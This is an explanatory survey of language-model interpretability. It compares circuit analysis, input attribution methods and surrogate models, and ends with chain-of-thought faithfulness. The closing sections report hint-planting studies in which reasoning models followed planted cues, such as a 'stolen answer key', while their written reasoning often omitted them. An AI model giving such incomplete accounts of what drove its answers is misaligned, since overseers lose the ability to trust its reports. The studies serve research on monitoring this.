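# Circuit analysis, attribution and external explanations of language models compared

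## What kinds of explanation can be given for a language model's output?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Engineers design the network and its training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's behaviour, and nobody writes down the resulting method. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover that method, or at least a usable account of it. The accounts fall roughly into three kinds. Input attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. External explanation substitutes something simpler for the model, such as a small imitation model or a reason in plain English. Circuit analysis traces the computation through the network's own parts.

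Circuit analysis, attribution and external explanations are all called "explanations", but they are closer to answers to different questions than to rival answers to the same one. The difference is easiest to see in a single example, which requires defining a few terms first.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the subsequent processing in terms of the residual stream, a running total for each position in the text. The total starts as the token's vector, and every later component adds its output to it.

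Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At the last word of a sentence, for example, a head computes a weight for every position up to that point, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the residual stream there. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The numbers these components produce on a given text are called activations. They change with every input, while the learned weights stay the same.

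After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Because every component only ever adds to the stream, the logits split into a sum (setting aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation):

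logits = (token vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers) × final matrix

Each attention head and MLP layer makes a direct contribution to the score of any given token, which a researcher can measure. A component can also affect the score indirectly by changing the input to later components, but the direct contributions don't show this effect.

Gradients also come up throughout the subject. A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as one logit, changes in response to a tiny change in a number in the input or inside the network. A single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all those numbers at once, so they take little compute.

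### The Mary and John sentence

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent language model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses this example in its study of how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each layer. It is tiny by present standards, which makes it easier to analyze. The paper calls the task indirect object identification, because the model must pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

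They measured how strongly the model favours "Mary" by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A single logit means little on its own, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits has a fixed meaning because its exponential is the ratio of the two probabilities. Subtraction also cancels whatever raises both logits equally, such as a person's name fitting well after "gave a drink to".

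Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other. GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over the remaining vocabulary. The logit difference therefore measures only how strongly the model favors "Mary" over "John", and an account of it may not explain why the model predicts a name there at all.

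### Three explanations of one word

An input attribution gives each token in this sentence a score for how much the output depended on it. A positive score means that the token pushed the output towards "Mary" and away from "John". In an invented example, "Mary" might score +2.1, the later "John" +1.4, the earlier "John" −0.3, and "store" and "drink" close to zero. The simplest way to get such scores is to remove or replace one token, run the model again and record the change. If the later "John" is replaced with "Anna", the sentence no longer gives any reason to prefer Mary to John as the recipient, so the logit difference would probably fall.

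Scores for individual tokens can show that the later "John" matters without showing that it matters *because it is a repetition*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes scores for pairs of tokens, which could give the two occurrences of "John" a joint score. Even a joint score would not show the steps from the repeated name to the output.

An external explanation gives a simple stand-in for the model that fits its behaviour or makes sense of it to a reader. The stand-in may be a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original's outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known example, LIME, which learns an interpretable model in the neighbourhood of one prediction. The stand-in may also be a handwritten rule, such as "output the name that occurs only once". On the sentences of Wang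 and colleagues, that rule always picks the indirect object, so it would agree with GPT-2 small's ranking of the two names 99.3% of the time. Or the stand-in may be a reason written by the model itself or by another model, such as "John is the one giving, so the drink must go to Mary."

A rule can fit a model's outputs without describing how the model computes them. The rule "output the first name in the text", for example, also yields "Mary" here. The two rules give different outputs on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the first-name rule yields "John". A tester who tried only sentences that name the recipient first could not tell which rule described the model better. More varied tests would rule out the first-name rule, but they still would not settle how the model computes its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding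 AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations.

Circuit analysis tries to identify the internal steps by which a network gets from its input to the word it outputs. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with the connections between them, that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for completing a sentence in which "John" appears twice and another name appears once. Some heads register that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Researchers support such claims with interventions, which are deliberate changes to one part of the computation made to see how they affect the output. One kind, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting its activation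 to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. Another, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Not every intervention provides good evidence, but being able to intervene distinguishes a circuit from a story about the network.

Circuit analysis, attribution and external explanation overlap. LIME belongs to attribution as much as to external explanation. It fits a surrogate model, usually a linear one whose inputs record only whether each word is present, and the surrogate's coefficients are scores for words. Several methods for finding circuits are attribution methods applied to internal components, and some models that write explanations of other models take those models' activations as input.

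### Being right about the model and sounding right

The written reason above, that John is doing the giving, would satisfy most readers, but GPT-2 small may not compute anything of the kind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge, even compared with an obviously poor one.

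Usefulness does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. Sun accordingly treats utility, or how much an explanation helps a user reach some goal, as a third property.

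Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be faithful without exception. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will diverge from the model on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and even between inputs. That seems right, and it applies to circuits too, since an explanation is not faithful merely because it describes heads and layers. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis can support the strongest claims, but they also warn that it often identifies one real pathway and misses others that contribute to the same behaviour.

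Explanations also differ in scope. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use the usual division between local explanations, which concern an individual prediction, and global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. The row of scores for the Mary and John sentence is local. The rule about the name that occurs once applies more widely, but it is hardly global, since it covers only one family of the sentences GPT-2 small can handle. Circuits vary in scope too. The circuit of Wang and colleagues covers the whole family, while other researchers trace the computation behind a single prompt.

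The last distinction is how much access to the model an explanation requires. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs, and white-box access as full access, including weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and might let a user see some activations or the probabilities of the next token. By these definitions, even the logit difference takes more than black-box access, because someone who sees only the word "Mary" cannot calculate it. For comparing kinds of explanation, a coarser division that counts these probabilities as output is usually enough. Surrogates, most written explanations and attribution by deleting words are then black-box methods, while attribution by gradients and circuit analysis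 need white-box access.

### Where the approaches came from

Much input attribution grew out of saliency methods developed in computer vision. In the early 2010s, researchers began using gradients to mark the pixels to which an image classifier's output was most sensitive. LIME, introduced in 2016, could build a surrogate model for any classifier, whatever its internal design. This work became the core of explainable AI, a field that mostly served people deciding whether to trust a particular prediction.

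Doubts about saliency methods grew in the late 2010s, partly because researchers found that some of them were insensitive to the model's parameters, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they explain the model. Circuit analysis began partly as a reaction. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who has confirmed that he coined it to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods. The first circuits work, a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI between March 2020 and April 2021, dealt with vision models. Some of those researchers then moved to Anthropic and began studying language models.

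There they met researchers in natural language processing, who did not fit the contrast. These researchers had occasionally borrowed saliency methods, but for years they had mainly studied the insides of language models, through attention patterns, individual neurons and small classifiers trained on activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount that some of them complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods. The label "mechanistic" has been used loosely ever since. Its strictest technical use requires a causal claim about the network's intermediate steps, while a broader use covers any study of a model's internals. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it sometimes indicates only which community a paper comes from.

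Explainable AI and circuit research use the word "attribution" for different objects. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components, and argues that all three rest on the same techniques, namely perturbation, gradients and linear approximation. For example, deleting the word "Mary" from a sentence and ablating an attention head are both perturbations. The results still support different claims, since a high score for "Mary" is a claim about the sentence and a high score for a head is a claim about GPT-2 small. "Feature attribution" is also ambiguous, because a feature in explainable AI is a piece of the input, such as a word or a pixel, while in circuit research it is a direction in the model's activations that represents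 a concept. "Input attribution" and "component attribution" are clearer names.

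## How do attribution methods score the input, and what do the scores mean?

An input attribution method takes a single number f(x) that the model computes, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and divides the credit for it among the parts of the input, x₁, …, xₙ. Every method explicitly or implicitly compares the real input with a baseline, an input with something missing. A black image is a reasonable baseline for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent, and the meaning of a score depends heavily on which baseline the analyst chooses.

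### Five methods and their baselines

Deletion, or leave-one-out, is the remove-and-rerun test from the Mary and John example:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without part i)

Scoring a prompt of n tokens takes n + 1 runs. The baseline is whatever replaces the removed token. Cutting the later "John" out of that sentence leaves the ungrammatical "went to the store, gave a drink to", whereas replacing it with "Anna" leaves a grammatical sentence that mentions a third person. The logit difference may fall by quite different amounts in the two cases, and part of the fall after cutting may come from the broken grammar rather than the missing name. ReAGent, one of the methods reviewed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), uses a second language model to write replacements that fit the context. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language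 Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) deals with the problem during training instead. Its model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing masked tokens, so unlike most language models, it has been trained on inputs where a mask stands for missing information.

Gradient times input avoids the repeated runs:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a token, xᵢ is a vector, so each coordinate is multiplied by its gradient and the products are summed. The sum is a linear estimate of how much the output would drop if xᵢ were set to zero, which makes the zero vector the implicit baseline. The estimate can fail where f is nonlinear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the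 score is zero, even though changing the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example above, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. If f is smooth enough, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They concede that it corresponds to no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so the zero vector represents complete unimportance. They found that a sum over 20 to 300 steps along the line usually came within 5% of the integral. They also argued that only their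 method satisfies a short list of axioms. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) supplies new sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within some class of methods.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Start from the baseline, add the parts of the input one at a time in some order, and record how much the output changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

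scoreᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other parts, and f(S) is the output when only those parts are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define f(S) as the model's expected output given the parts in S, so the baseline is a distribution of possible inputs rather than one blank, and they call the results SHAP values. The number of evaluations needed to compute these values exactly doubles with each added part, so in practice analysts approximate them. One approximation samples some of the orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, switches parts on and off in many combinations and fits a linear model to the outputs, as LIME does. It gives each combination the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With those weights,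 the coefficients of the linear model are the Shapley values. Deep SHAP instead passes contributions backward through the network's layers. These approximations usually treat the parts as independent of one another, though words in a sentence are not.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, but they can give different scores. For example, suppose f = min(x₁, x₂), the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

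Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. It starts with the logit as the total "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer, giving each neuron j a share in proportion to its contribution to each neuron k above it:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] × Rₖ

where aⱼ is the neuron's activation and wⱼₖ the weight of its connection to k. The denominator keeps the total constant from layer to layer, which *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) states as a conservation law. The user chooses no baseline, but there is one. Lundberg and Lee note that the method amounts to comparing every neuron with a reference activation of zero.

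Transformers need extra rules because attention heads multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the vectors they mix. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, splits the relevance of a product evenly between its factors. CP-LRP, a variant that *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares with AttnLRP, sends no relevance through the attention weights. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance exactly. The method is attractive because it is fast. An analyst can compute the scores in a single backward pass by multiplying the input by a modified gradient, as *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does.

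### Equal scores, opposite responses

Two small functions, AND and OR, show how the methods differ. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). AND is f = x₁·x₂, which equals 1 only if both x₁ and x₂ are 1. OR is f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, which equals 1 if either is 1. Both functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input.

| Method | AND: scores for x₁, x₂ | OR: scores for x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
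| Deletion | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

At the input (1, 1), deleting x₁ takes the output of AND from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1. Deleting x₁ from OR changes nothing because x₂ is still 1, so x₁ scores 0. The gradient with respect to x₁ gives the same scores, since it is x₂ for AND and 1 − x₂ for OR. Integrated gradients averages that gradient along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), where both inputs equal α. It therefore averages α for AND and 1 − α for OR, which gives 1/2 in both cases. Shapley values also give 1/2 for both functions, because they average the effect of adding x₁ over the two possible orders. Adding x₁ changes the output by 1 in only one of those orders, when it is added second for AND and first for OR.

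The scores (1/2, 1/2) therefore don't show whether removing one input would take the output to zero or leave it unchanged. In a prompt, an answer that depends on combining two facts resembles AND, and an answer that is stated twice resembles OR. Deleting one input at a time distinguishes the two cases, but it can also mislead. When deleting a token changes nothing, the usual reading, as Ferrando and colleagues describe it, is that the token has no influence. For OR, that reading would dismiss both inputs, although removing them together takes the output to zero.

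Relevance propagation, with products split evenly, also gives each input 1/2 for both functions as written above. But OR can also be written as 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). At (1, 1) the product is then zero and the constant 1 receives all the relevance, so both inputs score 0 even though the function is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues count this dependence on the implementation as a defect of LRP. It is a defect if the aim is to explain the input-output function, but less clearly so if the aim is to explain how a particular network computes it.

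### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem with AND and OR is general for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the output minus the output's average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Deletion is not complete, because its scores for AND sum to 2 while the output changes by 1.

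Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a little, say whether it rises or falls, and sees only the attribution scores. The theorem needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, with some of the baseline lying outside the small range in question. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet. Then, for any rule that the user applies to the scores,

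specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is calculated for the model in the class that makes it lowest. A coin toss that ignores the scores gives a specificity and sensitivity that sum to 1, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher sum.

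In the simplest case, with one feature and a single baseline point x′, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′). A function can have this difference whether it is rising or falling at x, because its slope can change between x′ and x. The general proof constructs a model with any chosen combination of local behaviour and score.

This is a worst-case result, so networks trained on real data might behave better than the class as a whole. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of which involved language. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

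Applying the theorem to language models requires some care. Its proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues assert without proof that it extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. Token embeddings are continuous, but a small step away from one usually leads to a vector that belongs to no token. People more often ask about a word's presence or absence, which has only two values, too few for the claimed extension. AND and OR show that equal scores can hide opposite responses in the two-valued case too, so the practical warning holds even without the theorem.

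The result has several exceptions. The common methods correctly recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A user can also always query the model directly by changing a feature and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect whether a model depends on any of ten features with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too steeply. Deletion is one such query, so it correctly measures the effect of removing a feature, but only that effect. Testing many features jointly is much harder because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

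Correlated features also limit attribution. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that one is close to a linear function of others. The paper's worked examples are decision-tree ensembles and linear regression, not language models.

### Long answers and long prompts

A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model writes its answer token by token, and each token becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the translation of "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help a great deal in predicting "noir", but the meaning of "noir" comes from "black". The same attribution method can give either "Le chien est" or "black" as the answer, depending on whether the analyst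 scores the model's own earlier words or holds them fixed and scores only the prompt.

Nguyen measured the size of the effect by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, on 120 factual questions. Of the total attribution, 29% went to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt and 36% to the chat template's formatting tokens, which carry no content. Such a map does not show that the prompt hardly mattered. Holding the answer fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without the answer fixed had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order.

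Even the choice between a logit and a probability affects attribution scores. Nguyen scored the same output token by its log-probability and then by its probability, which always rise and fall together, and the two rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47. The sample was small, the answers were at most 16 tokens long, and Nguyen tested only integrated gradients, so the exact figures may not carry over to other settings. But an attribution is hard to interpret unless readers know which number it divides up. For a single word, one remedy is the contrastive form that Ferrando and colleagues describe. It takes the gradient of the difference between the chosen token's score and that of a named alternative, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

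Mixture-of-experts models cause a further difficulty because they route each token to a few of many subnetworks, and the routing can switch abruptly as integrated gradients moves along its line. The gradient does not capture these jumps. In Nguyen's tests, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output was 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200, so adding steps did not reliably help. Holding the routing fixed cut the gap at 200 steps to 17%. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not strictly apply to a method that is not complete, but incompleteness is not an advantage. The rankings still beat random orderings in most deletion tests.

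With long prompts, analysts often score units larger than tokens. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as scoring each unit of context, such as a retrieved document or an earlier turn of dialogue, by its contribution to the whole response. ContextCite, a method from 2024, computes such scores using the joint probability of the generated text. Scoring larger units requires fewer removals but doesn't locate the relevant sentence. It also doesn't solve the OR problem. If a document states a fact that the model also learned in training, deleting the document may leave the answer unchanged even though the model would have used it. Where token-level detail matters, relevance propagation can provide it with little compute. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP to find which tokens matter in long prompts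 that ask a model to design algorithms.

A document can also influence a model's conclusion indirectly, by shaping the first step of its written reasoning. Nguyen writes that Walker and Ewetz designed CAGE (2025) because existing context attribution methods ignored how earlier generated tokens influence later ones. This omission presumably matters most for models that reason at length before answering, since the prompt may affect the final answer largely through that reasoning.

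### Interactions between tokens

A score for a pair of tokens can record what their separate scores leave out. For two inputs it is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

which equals +1 for AND and −1 for OR. The sign therefore separates the two functions that integrated gradients and Shapley values could not tell apart. A positive value means that the inputs do more together than the sum of what each does alone, and a negative value that they partly duplicate each other.

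Interactions between tokens are hard to score because there are so many pairs. A prompt of 2,048 tokens has about 2.1 million, before counting groups of three. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds some information about these interactions to the scores for individual tokens. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient for one token changes as another token changes. The computation is slow for long inputs. Splitting the text into overlapping windows nearly halves the running time, but the method then cannot measure an interaction between two tokens that never share a window.

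### Attention weights as a shortcut

Attention weights can be read as attribution scores with almost no extra computation, but whether they explain a model's predictions is disputed. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued against treating them as explanations. Working mainly with recurrent networks that used attention, they found that the weights often correlated poorly with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could leave a prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year that the conclusion depends on what one wants from an explanation. They also objected that substituting new weights for one example at a time does not show that a trained model would ever produce those weights.

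The case against raw attention weights is stronger for transformers than the original dispute might suggest. A head multiplies each weight by a vector, so a large weight on a short vector moves little information. Models also tend to put heavy attention on the first token regardless of its content. Later layers attend to positions that earlier layers have already mixed, so the position of "John" may also hold information from other words. Ferrando and colleagues report that methods that account for the vectors and combine the layers have done well on classification benchmarks, but that the usual way of combining layers has been criticized for its simplistic assumptions. Attention weights are better evidence of where a head reads from than of why the model gave its answer.

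### Which training examples mattered?

Training-data attribution looks for the causes of an output in the training corpus instead of the prompt. Influence functions use gradients to estimate how the model's loss on the output would change if training had given slightly more weight to a particular example. In a related method, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of the model towards the generated text and another away from it, then compares their losses on the training data. OLMoTrace, which Barez and colleagues cover in their survey, uses a simpler method, searching the corpus for passages that appear word for word in the output. A match proves that the passage was available in training, but not that the output depended on it. An influence estimate is a causal claim, but only retraining could check it directly. Neither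 result can replace an input attribution, because it doesn't show how the output depends on the prompt. GPT-2 small may have learned to expect a name after "gave a drink to" from thousands of sentences about people giving each other things, but those sentences cannot explain why it predicts "Mary" in this sentence and would predict "John" in another.

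## What can a surrogate model or a written explanation tell us?

Scores for individual tokens don't show how the tokens combine. An external explanation can describe this in a more usable form, such as a rule or a written paragraph. But the added content may come from the fitting procedure or the paragraph's writer rather than from the model.

### Fitting a smaller model to the outputs

LIME builds its surrogate around one input. To explain the logit difference for the Mary and John sentence, it makes many variants by deleting words at random and runs the model on each of them. It then weights each variant z by its closeness to the original sentence x:

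π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a measure of distance, and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g(z) = b + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ, in which zᵢ is 1 if word i is still there and 0 if it is gone. The fit minimises

Σ over variants of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + a penalty for using many words

and the coefficient aᵢ becomes the score for word i.

Whether LIME separates AND from OR depends on σ, a setting that has nothing to do with the model. Suppose the intact input (1, 1) has a weight of 1, the two inputs with one part missing have 0.5 each, the empty input has 0.1, and there is no penalty. In the best linear fit, both coefficients are then 0.8 for AND and 0.2 for OR. With equal weights on all four inputs, the coefficients are 1/2 for both functions, the same as the Shapley values. With a weight near zero on the empty input, they approach the deletion scores, 1 for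 AND and 0 for OR.

A LIME surrogate approximates the model only near one input. To cover a whole task, an analyst can distil the model into a set of rules or a decision tree. The analyst runs the model on many inputs, records its outputs, and trains the tree to reproduce them. Training adds one yes-or-no question at a time, each chosen because it best separates the recorded outputs. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is an if-then rule. Unlike any linear model, a tree can represent AND exactly, using two questions. It outputs 0 if x₁ is absent and otherwise outputs the value of x₂.

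A decision tree with d levels of questions can have 2^d endpoints, so only a shallow tree is readable. The tree also needs suitable questions. A small tree could imitate GPT-2 small's choice of name in the Mary and John sentences if one of its questions were "Is the first name the one that appears twice?" If its questions could only check whether a given word is present, it would need separate branches for every pair of names. Somebody has to think of the right question before fitting the tree, which is realistic for a narrow task but not for open-ended text.

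### Fidelity is not faithfulness

The usual measure of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which its output agrees with the model's. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful to how the model reaches its outputs, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model screens loan applications and rejects exactly those applicants who have missed a payment, while its surrogate rejects exactly those who have taken out a payday loan. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 have done both or neither, and 50 have done only one. The surrogate agrees with the model on the 950, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it ignores missed payments.

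If we now change B alone in every application, adding a payday loan where there was none and removing it where there was one, the surrogate reverses all 1,000 of its decisions and the model reverses none. They then agree on only 50 applications, so fidelity falls from 95% to 5%. An applicant who avoided payday loans because of the surrogate would not have changed the model's decision.

Fidelity therefore depends on the surrogate, the model and the inputs on which they are compared. It is good evidence of faithfulness only if those inputs distinguish between the explanations being considered. LIME has an advantage over a tree distilled from unmodified applications, in which the link between A and B remains. LIME deletes words independently, which breaks the link if A and B are different words, although the resulting text is often unnatural.

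### The model's own reasons

A language model can also explain its answer in words, either before or after giving it. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, so it is only a report, which may or may not be accurate. Text written beforehand, known as chain of thought, can be part of the computation that produces the answer, because the model reads it while answering. But it may not be the whole computation, or even the part that determines the answer.

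*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the reasoning instead of being settled in advance. The chain must be complete, disclosing every critical cause, though not every internal computation. It must also be sound by the standards of logic or the relevant field. This last condition differs from the others, because a model can reason badly, and a faithful report of bad reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede this but still treat all four conditions as necessary.

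They also used GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% of the papers rely on chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, either in their method or in a claim about safety. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the estimate was 40%.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

The most common way to test these accounts is to plant a cause and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by reordering the multiple-choice options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on the new question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and instead contained detailed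 arguments for the wrong answers.

Those models are long obsolete, and neither was trained in extended reasoning, which later became standard. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had this training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct outcomes raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

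*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then answered them again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. The hints included a statement attributing that option to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a supposedly stolen answer key. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the case as influenced and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to size.

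DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model in between. Because of these differences, the two figures do not establish that the model improved, only that how often a model admits to using a hint is not a fixed property of the model.

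The choice of judge alone can change the result substantially. Young also tried a pipeline that first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unmatched chains to a panel of three models. For the professor hint, the pipeline found acknowledgement in 97.3% of influenced cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 as judge found it in 53.9%. The phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion, which is closer to what faithfulness requires but leaves more room for disagreement.

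Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint, from 35.5% when the hint appealed to the model's own supposed earlier answer to 79.4% for the stolen answer key. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces contained an acknowledgement, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, including the hints. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete account.

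Hint tests check only one planted cause, so a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still misdescribe the other causes of the answer. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But if a quarter or more of the answers influenced by a hint don't acknowledge it, that is enough to refute the assumption that a model's stated reasons include everything that influenced its answer.

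### Do the written steps do any work?

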